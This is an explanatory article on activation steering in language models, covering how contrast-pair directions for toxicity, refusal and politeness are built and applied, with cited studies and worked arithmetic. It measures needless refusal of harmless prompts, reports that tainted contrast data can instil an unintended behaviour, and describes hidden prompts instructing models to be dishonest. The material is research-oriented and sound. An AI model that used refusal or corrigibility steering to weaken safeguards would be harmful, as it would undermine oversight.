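# Steering toxicity, refusal and politeness in language models with activation directions: how to do it and how well it holds up

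## What an activation direction is and how steering uses it

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it predicts the next piece of a text. Activation steering changes how the model writes by changing these numbers while it runs. Researchers compare the activations on two sets of examples, such as courteous replies and rude ones, and take the average difference. The result is an activation direction, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing from rude to courteous. Adding it to the activations while the model writes tends to make the reply more courteous, and subtracting it tends to make the reply ruder. Steering doesn't change the prompt or what the model learned in training.

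### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) breaks their work into five steps. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might become 1777). A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a list of often more than a thousand numbers. Each layer in a stack then transforms the vector, mixing in information from other tokens. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Finally, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

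An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early steering work used, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 480 activations, each containing 1,600 numbers.

These vectors are useful because they incorporate context. The word "bad" enters the first layer as the same vector in "that was bad" and in "not too bad". A few layers later the two vectors differ, because the model has incorporated the "not too". Braun reports that early layers mostly capture grammar and local meaning, while the middle and later ones build more abstract representations. Tone is one of these more abstract properties, since no single word determines it.

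Layers do not overwrite the activation they receive. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each layer reads the current activation, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. After layer L it equals

h = e + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_L

where e is the token's starting vector and each d is what one layer added. The part of a layer called attention moves information from one token's stream to another's; the rest works on each token alone.

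### Why an added vector changes the words

Steering puts one more term into that sum. At a chosen layer, the program replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Some of αv therefore reaches the final step, where the model scores each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the activation and a stored vector for that token. This raises the scores of tokens whose stored vectors point along v and lowers the scores of those whose vectors point against it.

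As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has reached "I hate you because you are so" and the next word can only be "awful", with a score of 2, or "lovely", with a score of 0. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives "awful" 88% and "lovely" 12%. If the added vector lowers the first score by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5, the probability of "lovely" rises to 73%. Once the program has picked "lovely", the next prediction starts from a text that contains it, so changing one word can change the rest of the sentence.

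Adding v also affects the output indirectly, and this probably matters more in practice because steering is usually applied at a middle layer. Every later layer then takes in a stream that contains v, which changes what that layer computes. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this indirect effect for refusal and found that it travels mainly through the content that attention copies between tokens, and hardly at all through changes in which tokens attention draws on.

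### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering assumes that a single direction can represent something like politeness. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 Anthropic paper, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be any property of a text. For steering, the hypothesis means that a behaviour corresponds to a direction, and that moving further along the direction gives more of the behaviour.

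In symbols, an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where b is a constant, each w is the direction for one feature and each x says how strongly that feature is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in an informal note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, picks out two properties as the core of the idea: features combine by adding, and a feature grows more intense as its vector gets longer. If both held exactly and v were the politeness direction, adding αv would raise politeness by α and touch nothing else in the sum.

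For steering to work in practice, the same direction should also work in every context, or a vector computed on emails will fail on chat. Different features should have perpendicular directions, because otherwise steering one also changes others. Braun calls these conditions idealised and expects the effect to level off eventually as the steering vector gets longer, but argues that partly meeting the conditions is often enough.

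The intuition goes back to word vectors, the forerunners of today's activations. Around 2013, researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". Even then, how well this arithmetic worked depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, got 75% of analogies right on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

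The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, because some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". They want each claim to name one model, one place in that model, one feature and one set of texts, so that others can test it and could show it to be false.

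A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why it matters how researchers define the concept they are looking for. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation, could tell white pieces from black ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers trained the probes to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead, accuracy reached 99% at one of the middle layers. The model did encode the pieces linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour. Likewise, if a politeness direction fails, the model might have no such direction, or the researchers' notion of politeness might not match the one the model uses.

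Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a feature can be read off the activations, which probes provide evidence about. The second is that the model uses that representation to produce its output, which steering provides evidence about. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a related geometric distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A steering direction is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule for measuring activations. They are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of the same length, but they change differently when the model's internals are rescaled. If we make one coordinate ten times larger and shrink the later weights to match, the model's outputs stay the same, but the displacement's entry for that coordinate grows tenfold while the probe's entry shrinks to a tenth.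 A probe that detects rudeness very well can therefore make a poor steering direction.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

People were already controlling a model's text by changing its activations before 2023, but their methods were more laborious. One method from 2020 used a separately trained classifier to nudge the activations. Another from 2022 searched for each vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train the models.

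*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that the difference between a model's activations on two prompts can be used to steer it. The method, activation addition, starts from two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers run the model on each, record the activations at one layer, subtract the second set from the first, multiply the difference by a strength, and add the result at the same layer when the model runs on another prompt. The result is a short stack of vectors, one for each token position in the pair, and they add it at only some positions of the new prompt. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love-minus-hate difference added, it wrote that "you are so beautiful" and that it wanted to be with you forever.

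Single completions like that are weak evidence because they can be cherry-picked, but Turner and colleagues also measured how often steering worked. They applied a wedding direction at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn and counted the completions that mentioned weddings. The direction already had an effect at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and weakened after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. A topic is an easy target, though, because the model only has to use the word "wedding", and there is no such shortcut for declining a request or softening a tone.

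A direction computed from a single pair of prompts also includes unintended differences between them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in feeling, but also in spelling, in how common they are and in the words that usually follow them, and the subtraction keeps all these differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, noted that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the prompt. To address this, their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over hundreds of contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they show the behaviour. Accidental differences vary from pair to pair, so averaging tends to cancel them and keep the intended difference, which the pairs share.

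Their pairs were two-option questions. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Each pair contains the same question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The researchers record the activation at that letter, average the differences across pairs to get a single vector, called a difference in means, and add it at every token after the user's prompt.

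They tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, including refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In one example, a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy direction added at strength 2, the reply called this a great idea. At strength −2, the reply rejected the idea and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. The direction came entirely from the answer letters A and B, yet it changed free-form prose. This is better evidence that the average captured something about the behaviour itself than any multiple-choice score.

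### What counts as toxic, as a refusal, as polite

This research usually measures toxicity by a classifier's score. Turner and colleagues had the model continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for testing how readily models produce toxic text. They then scored each continuation with the Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is likely to seem to a reader. A steering method that "reduces toxicity" has reduced that score, which includes any mistakes the classifier makes. For example, a classifier might rate Braun's sentence "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking" as toxic because it contains an insulting word, even though it insults nobody.

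Refusal means declining a request, but "more refusal" can mean different things because studies measure it differently. Researchers mostly count two opposite errors. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Some studies use other measures. For example, Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the refusing option in a two-option question. Separately, they had GPT-4 rate written answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. GPT-4 served as a model judge, which is a second language model that scores outputs against written instructions.

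Politeness is the least precisely defined of the three. "Send me the file" and "Could you send me the file when you have a moment?" make the same request, but readers take their tone differently. Researchers therefore measure politeness with ratings from people or a model judge. Readers disagree about tone, and what sounds courteous to a stranger can sound cold to a friend, so a politeness score always depends on who did the rating and what instructions they had. Politeness is also distinct from toxicity and refusal, since a curt answer can be impolite without being toxic and a refusal can be polite.

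### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want a politer model ask for politeness in the prompt. Developers with more resources fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Steering differs from both in the resources it needs, how finely it adjusts the model's behaviour, and what access to the model it requires.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
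|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | The model's weights | The activations, during the run only |
| Main cost | Writing and testing instructions | Training, which needs extra memory and time | Running the model on contrast pairs |
| Changing the degree | Reword the instructions | Usually train again | Change one number |
| Access needed | Ordinary use of the model | The weights, or a provider's training service | Reading and altering activations mid-run |

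Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors, and computed a CAA direction in less than five minutes on one. A research group could easily manage either at that model size. The saving in memory may matter more with larger models, because computing a direction only requires running the model forward, while training also requires working backward through every layer to find out how to change the weights. Using a direction adds very little computation. In GPT-2-XL, it takes 1,600 additions per token, compared with about three billion arithmetic operations for the model itself.

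The adjustable strength is the more distinctive advantage, though changing it does not affect every behaviour evenly. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change or correct the system, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at strength +1. For sycophancy, the probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the sycophancy direction made the model slightly less sycophantic on these questions.

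The main practical limit on steering is that it requires access to a model's internal activations. Someone using a model through a chat window or a standard API can only send and receive text, so published steering work relies heavily on models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Companies can also steer their own closed models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which shifted the model's output towards the bridge. Steering can be combined with prompting and fine-tuning, and a developer can remove the direction at any time without retraining the model.

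## Building the contrast examples and computing the direction

Computing a steering direction as a difference in means takes minutes and requires no training. Choosing the examples is harder, because the direction contains every consistent difference between the two groups, including unintended ones.

### From examples to a vector

Running the model on an example produces many activations, and the researcher has to decide which to keep. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the last token has the most context. Panickssery and colleagues kept the activation at the answer letter. For longer texts, researchers often average the activations over every token, since a rude comment may be rude in several places.

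The rest is one line of arithmetic:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Suppose a model's activations contain only three numbers. Two positive examples give (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average to (4, 1, 1). Two negative examples give (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives the direction v = (3, −1, 0).

If the examples come in pairs, the researcher can subtract within each pair first. The differences are (2, 0, 1) and (4, −2, −1), and their average is again (3, −1, 0). The two methods always give the same result when the groups are equally large, so shuffling the pairs would not change v. Pairing helps when choosing the examples, because the researcher has to match each positive example with a similar negative one. It also makes odd pairs easy to spot. Here the third number rises by 1 in one pair and falls by 1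 in the other, so its average change is 0, while the first number rises in both pairs, so its average change is positive.

### Where the contrast comes from

The table gives an example of each common source. The instruction pair is invented for illustration.

| Source | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt pair | "Love" | "Hate" |
| Multiple-choice items | A question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour | The same question followed by the other letter |
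| Opposed instructions | "Answer courteously. Can I return this jacket?" | "Answer curtly. Can I return this jacket?" |
| Labelled text | Comments that readers marked as harmless | Comments that readers marked as toxic |
| Target text and general text | Fantasy stories | A broad sample of ordinary text |

A single prompt pair is very easy to write, but the direction computed from it reflects every difference between the two prompts. Multiple-choice items give much tighter control because the two inputs differ by only one letter, but someone has to express the behaviour as a choice between two answers. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a collection that people at Anthropic had written, and used GPT-4 to write those for refusal and hallucination. The format suits a question like "Do you consent to this change?" better than it suits politeness, which depends more on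 wording than on what the speaker decides.

Opposed instructions suit tone better, since a courteous and a curt reply to the same question can have the same content. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting a direction in four open models, using task instructions, the model's own decisions, or personality descriptions. They found that a model's self-reported appetite for risk and its actual behavior respond to largely separate directions. A direction built from questionnaire answers may therefore change how the model describes itself without much changing its behavior. The sycophancy direction from Panickssery and colleagues did transfer from answer letters to free prose, so this failure isn't inevitable, but researchers have to test for it.

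Researchers can use existing labelled text as examples. A common choice for toxicity is Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels. Examples written for the purpose can work better than real text, though. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analysed how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that kept getting stuck in loops. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and built a direction for looping from them. This direction worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's real attempts. One plausible reason is that a real attempt also contains a particular problem, some working and some mistakes, all of which enter the average.

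### Subtracting the general mean

Some targets, such as "fantasy story", have no natural opposite, so it is hard to choose negative examples for them. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed averaging the activations on the target text and subtracting the average on a sample of general text.

The subtraction is necessary because activations do not cluster around zero. They share a large offset, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation on the target text as

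x = sf + b + n

where f is the direction for the target, s is how strongly the example shows it, b is the shared offset and n is everything particular to that example. Over many examples n averages out, leaving roughly sf + b. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves a multiple of f.

In the small example, adding 10 to the third number of all four activations changes the positive average to (4, 1, 11). This points mostly along the third number, so it is a poor estimate of the behaviour's direction. The difference in means is still (3, −1, 0), because the negative average contains the same 10. A researcher with no negative examples could subtract a general mean instead. If that mean happened to equal the average of all four activations, (2.5, 1.5, 11), the result would be (1.5, −0.5, 0), which is the same direction as the difference in means at half the length.

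Jorgensen and colleagues checked the effect of mean-centring by listing the vocabulary tokens furthest along each vector in GPT-2-XL. Without mean-centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, fantasy produced "enchanted" and "mystical", and science fiction produced "interstellar". They also built directions in GPT-J-6B for six simple word tasks, such as answering a country's name with its capital. Mean-centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, but did not help at every layer. It is mainly useful when there is only one group of examples, because a contrast between two opposed groups already removes the offset.

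### When the contrast contains something else

Averaging over many pairs cannot remove an accidental difference that all the pairs share. Suppose every positive example in the small model is also longer than its partner, and the extra length adds 2 to the third number. The direction becomes (3, −1, 2), and adding more pairs with the same flaw would not change it. Matching the two groups on everything except the behaviour prevents this.

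Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue the first halves of toxic comments while steering it with mean-centred directions. One direction came from "loving" text written by GPT-3.5, and another came from ordinary non-toxic comments. The loving direction reduced toxicity the most, but it also made the continuations more cheerful. The non-toxic direction reduced toxicity without making them much more positive. Loving text differs from average text in mood as well as toxicity, so steering with the loving direction changed both.

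Topic causes the same problem with labelled comments. If the toxic comments mostly come from arguments about politics and the harmless ones from discussions of gardening, the direction will partly represent the difference between those topics. To avoid this, researchers can draw both groups from the same discussions, or write a courteous and a rude reply to each message. They also need to check length, because refusals are often shorter than answers. A refusal direction may therefore partly represent brevity unless they trim the answers or pick longer refusals.

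With multiple-choice items, the letter itself can enter the direction. If a share p of the positive examples end in (A), and the rest end in (B), the difference in means contains

(2p − 1) × (activation for "A" − activation for "B")

on top of the behaviour. When the behaviour is always option (A), p is 1 and the whole letter difference stays in. At p = 0.7, 40% of it remains. At p = 0.5 it disappears, so the remedy is to swap the order of the options in half the questions.

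Panickssery and colleagues checked for this problem by plotting the activations in two dimensions. The activations always separated by answer letter. If the questions captured the behaviour, the activations should also separate by whether the answer showed that behaviour. This second separation appeared about a third of the way through the layers, often abruptly. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A contrast that doesn't separate by behaviour at any layer is unlikely to give a useful direction.

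If the opposed instructions always use "courteously" in the positive examples and "curtly" in the negative ones, the average keeps the difference between those two words along with any difference in tone. Researchers can vary the phrasing, using "be kind to the customer" in one pair and "mind your manners" in another. They can also record activations on the reply instead of the instruction, though the instruction still affects those activations. A stricter option is to remove the instruction after the model has written its replies and run the model again on the question and reply alone, so that the direction has to come from the reply.

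Errors in the labels do less harm than shared differences. If a share e of the pairs have their labels swapped at random, the expected direction is (1 − 2e)v, so swapping 20% of the pairs shortens it to 60% of its length without changing where it points. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this with 800 pairs per behaviour, on six behaviours such as power-seeking. Swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, and steering at a fixed strength got noticeably worse only beyond about 20%. A higher strength can make up for much of the loss. Replacing the ordinary mean with one that gives less weight to outlying activations brought the results close to those from clean data, except when 40% of the labels were wrong. Anderson and colleagues also found that if more than 10 to 20% of the pairs consistently show some other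 behaviour, the direction can begin to produce that behaviour, so it is worth checking where contrast examples or a downloaded vector come from.

### Building contrasts automatically

Matching examples by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss an unintended difference between them. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the work for steering from one word to another. Each example is a short list of clues that points to a word without containing it. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the positive list might be "money, finance, teller, account" and the negative list "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the topic constant, while the others capture the difference between the two words.

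The program finds related words in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and GPT-4o discards the unsuitable ones. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. One filter drops pairs that give the answer away or differ in length by more than two tokens. GPT-4o checks that the remaining pairs are balanced and match in subject matter. Another filter trains a probe to distinguish the model's activations on positive lists from those on negative lists, and rejects lists the probe cannot distinguish well enough. A final pass removes near-duplicates, leaving about 130 of the 500 pairs.

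The activations matter as well as the words. Wang and colleagues also built a direction by subtracting the words' starting vectors from the lookup table, without running the model on any clues. On sentences that already called for the target word, this direction scored 0.43 out of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.28 for the clue-based one. It also raised perplexity about eleven times as much as the clue-based direction did.

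The researchers then applied the method to behaviours. For refusal, the target word was "refusal", and the words to steer away from were "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". They chose these by hand, so this part was not fully automatic. They averaged the three resulting directions into one and compared it with CAA. The test included 120 prompts the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, such as "Draft a short resignation letter for me." A second test used the same design for honesty, defined as correcting a user who is wrong. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it showed the target behaviour.

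| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: harmless prompts | Honesty: misleading claims | Honesty: reasonable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| AutoLexSteer | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

High scores are good on harmful requests and misleading claims, but on the other prompts they mean that the model refuses or disagrees for no reason. CAA raised needless refusal by 0.50 and AutoLexSteer by 0.20, even though AutoLexSteer had the larger effect where refusal was appropriate. This kind of test is worth copying because a direction that made the model refuse everything would score well if tested only on harmful requests.

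The reason the clue lists did better is less clear. They avoid answer letters and control for length, but their direction is also an average of three, and averaging helps by itself. In the word experiments, going from one source word to five raised the score from 1.28 to 1.46. GPT-4o wrote the clues and the harmless prompts and also scored the replies, so any quirk in how it treats refusals could affect all three. Wang and colleagues tested behaviour in only one model and call those results preliminary.

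### Giving some examples more weight

A plain average over the examples gives a mild insult the same weight as a threat. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) argues that weak examples and unrelated content make the average noisy, and that a few tokens can dominate it. The paper weights each example by an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one example had slightly more weight in training.

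Sentence openings with two possible endings each define the concept. For example, "She looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" can end in "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". An example gets a high score if training on it would make the endings that show the concept more likely without changing the model's other predictions much. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The scores differ by layer, so an example can have a large weight at one layer and almost none at another.

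In the small example, if the two positives get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their average changes from (4, 1, 1) to (3.4, 1, 1.6), and the direction becomes (2.4, −1, 0.6). Dixon and colleagues use their weights in a more elaborate kind of steering. For each number in the activation, they fit a scale and a shift that map one group of examples onto the other. If the scale is fixed at 1, the shift is the difference in means.

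They tested two versions of this mapping with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments. With LinEAS, which fits all layers together, the weights reduced toxicity further without changing accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B, a model judge classified 34.4% of unsteered continuations as toxic, compared with 9.5% for unweighted LinEAS and 1.8% with the weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 26.8%, 10.1% and 5.2%. The gain was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the weights lowered Gemma's rate from 4.1% to 3.4%.

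With AcT, which fits one layer at a time, the weights cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from 51.7% to 27.6%, about what guessing among four options would give. When the target was a simple object such as a balloon, Llama mentioned it in 2.9% of outputs with the weighted version and 25.1% with the unweighted one. Influence weighting is therefore promising for a broad concept like toxicity, but we can't tell from these results what it would do in plain CAA. It also takes far more computation than averaging, since the scores require a backward pass through the model for every example.

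### Principal components, probes and trained vectors

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. For the four activations in the small example, that direction is about (1, −0.32, −0.19), and its cosine similarity to v is 0.98. Panickssery and colleagues note that earlier work also found the two methods to give similar vectors. The vectors agree when the behaviour is the largest source of variation. But principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so on multiple-choice items it could just as well return the difference between "A" and "B". It also doesn't determine which end of the direction is positive, so someone has to check.

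A trained probe does use the labels, and it learns the weights that best separate the two groups. The resulting direction can differ from the difference in means. If a number is much higher on average in polite replies but varies widely, a probe may give it almost no weight and rely on a smaller, steadier difference instead. That number may still be important for producing politeness, which is another reason a good probe can make a poor steering direction. Probes are often more useful for checking a contrast, as in AutoLexSteer's filter.

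Researchers can also train the steering vector, adjusting it step by step until the steered model produces the replies they want. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that trained vectors steer better than differences in means and reduce quality less. Hewitt also rejects the idea that a difference in means is more "natural", and considers averages in such a high-dimensional space odd too. However, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks depending only on its strength, so a vector that works at one strength does not necessarily represent a single concept.

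### Single neurons

A direction can also come from the model's own neurons, with no contrast examples. Neurons make up most of the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Each neuron computes one number from the activation and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these fixed vectors as steering directions. They searched for suitable neurons based on what makes each one fire and what it contributes to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. In open models, the neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

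This is surprising because many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons, since one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Dixon and colleagues still give this as a reason why steering with neurons is unstable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

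For steering, the vector a neuron adds matters more than what activates the neuron, because the researcher adds that vector directly, whether or not the neuron fires. This method also avoids the problem of mismatched contrast examples because it doesn't use any. But the researcher has to find the right neuron, and could easily mistake one that only adds "please" for one that contributes politeness.

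## Choosing where, how and how strongly to apply the direction

After computing a direction, a researcher still has to choose which layer and tokens to change, which operation to use and how strongly to apply it. Theory narrows the options but doesn't determine the best one, so researchers compare settings on validation prompts, which they keep separate from the contrast examples and the final test prompts. When they compare fifty settings, the best score is partly due to luck, so only prompts that weren't used to choose the setting can give a fair estimate of how well it works.

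### The layer

Researchers usually try the middle layers first. Early activations may not represent the behaviour yet. In Llama 2, for example, refusing and complying answers only separated about a third of the way through the network. Near the end, few layers remain to turn the change into different text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered at layer 40 because half of the network still came after it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) also chose layers near the midpoint in its tests on ten models. A poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense.

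A layer sweep checks this for a particular model and behaviour. The researcher runs the contrast examples once to get the activations at every layer, and computes a direction for each layer from them. The researcher then steers at one layer at a time, generates replies to the validation prompts, and scores both the behaviour and the quality of the text. Each layer needs testing at several strengths, because a strength that is too weak at one layer may be too strong at another. Testing eight layers at five strengths on 50 prompts would require 2,000 replies. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) first discards any strength that produces too many invalid outputs, then ranks the layers by the best effect that any remaining strength reaches. A second stage picks the strength for the top-ranked layer.

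The middle layers are only a starting point, because the best layers to steer vary between models. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered five models towards traits such as conscientiousness and measured the probability of the matching yes-or-no answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, steering early layers had little effect, steering layer 15 helped, and steering some other layers did worse than no steering. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probability of the conscientious answer was 52% when steering layers 21 to 23 and 85% when steering the last three layers. These results are for one-word answers, so the best layers for generating a polite paragraph could be different.

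Some methods avoid the sweep by scoring each layer from the contrast activations alone. One existing score is higher for layers where the two groups lie far apart and the pair differences point the same way. TopoSteer gives higher scores to layers where the differences are widely spread, measured as the length of the shortest network of lines joining them. With one steered layer, it raised matching answers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 77.6% to 83.4%, compared with 80.0% for a randomly chosen layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, every method came within half a point of the random choice. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a method that tests candidate layers on validation prompts and picks layers for each input. It averaged 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9% and took 16 minutes instead of 8 for all six traits, so testing the layers directly seems worth the extra time.

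The best layer to steer can vary by input, so any single choice is a compromise. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small artificial model in which some inputs need steering at layer 1 and others at layer 2, and steering at the wrong layer moves the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. Steering several layers at once can help, but adding more layers doesn't always improve the result. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the layers chosen by TopoSteer gave 72.8% with one layer, 81.4% with two and 80.5% with three.

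### The token positions

The program can add the direction to the prompt's tokens, the generated tokens, or both. Steering the prompt's tokens affects the reply because later tokens attend to their activations. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares this to adding an instruction to the prompt, which also affects the reply through attention. Steering the generated tokens also changes their activations directly.

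In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four placements. They generated at most 32 tokens per output and, for each placement, raised the strength until most outputs became incoherent.

| Steered tokens | Breaking strength, Gemma-2B | Breaking strength, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
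| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 10 would have a mild effect if applied only to the last prompt token but would ruin the output if applied to every token. A published strength means little unless the paper also states which tokens it was applied to.

Steering all tokens can still work better than steering only the response when the prompt asks for the opposite behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests in which hidden instructions told Qwen3.6-27B to be dismissive or dishonest. Steering all tokens raised compassion and honesty scores to about 80 each, while steering only the response raised them to about 65 and 50, respectively. A plausible explanation is that changing the prompt's activations weakens the bad instruction before the model starts to reply.

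Steering every token can lower the quality of the text. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) tested steering Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6, and a model judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one only 38% of the time. A version that steered only some tokens kept perplexity at 27.2 on its lightest setting. Steering fewer tokens also means less steering overall, so a fair comparison has to match the two versions on how much they reduce toxicity. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that written prompts also act unevenly and can change the activations strongly at some positions and barely at others.

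### Four operations

Three of the four common operations depend on how much of v an activation already contains. This is

c(h) = (h · v) / (v · v)

For the politeness direction v = (3, −1, 0) and the activation h = (1, 2, 1), the dot product h · v is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 and v · v is 9 + 1 = 10, so c(h) = 0.1. The component of h along v is 0.1v, or (0.3, −0.1, 0).

| Operation | Formula for h′ | Result for h | Assumption |
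|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | (2.5, 1.5, 1) at α = 0.5 | The same push suits every activation |
| Removal | h − c(h)v | (0.7, 2.1, 1) | A component of zero means that the behaviour is absent |
| Affine steering | h − c(h)v + c(m)v + αv | (4, 1, 1) at α = 1 | The averages of the two groups mark meaningful levels of the behaviour |
| Rotation | h − p + ‖p‖(a cos θ + b sin θ) | (1.69, 1.77, 0) at θ = 0° | Where the activation points matters, and its length should stay the same |

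In the affine formula, m is the average activation on the negative examples. In the rotation formula, a and b are perpendicular unit vectors that define a plane, p is the part of h in that plane, and ‖p‖ is its length. θ is the target angle between a and the rotated part.

Removing the direction leaves no strength to tune, but it also can't make a model more polite or only slightly less polite. The other three operations can change an activation by degrees.

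### The affine critique of addition

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose we measure politeness on a scale where the average rude example is at 0 and the average polite one is at 1. In the contrast examples used to compute v, the rude average is (1, 2, 1), so h is at 0. One of the polite examples, k = (3, 1, 2), is at 0.7. Adding 0.5v moves h to 0.5, halfway to polite, and k to 1.2, beyond the average polite example. The same strength therefore produces a neutral tone in one context and possibly a gushing one in the other.

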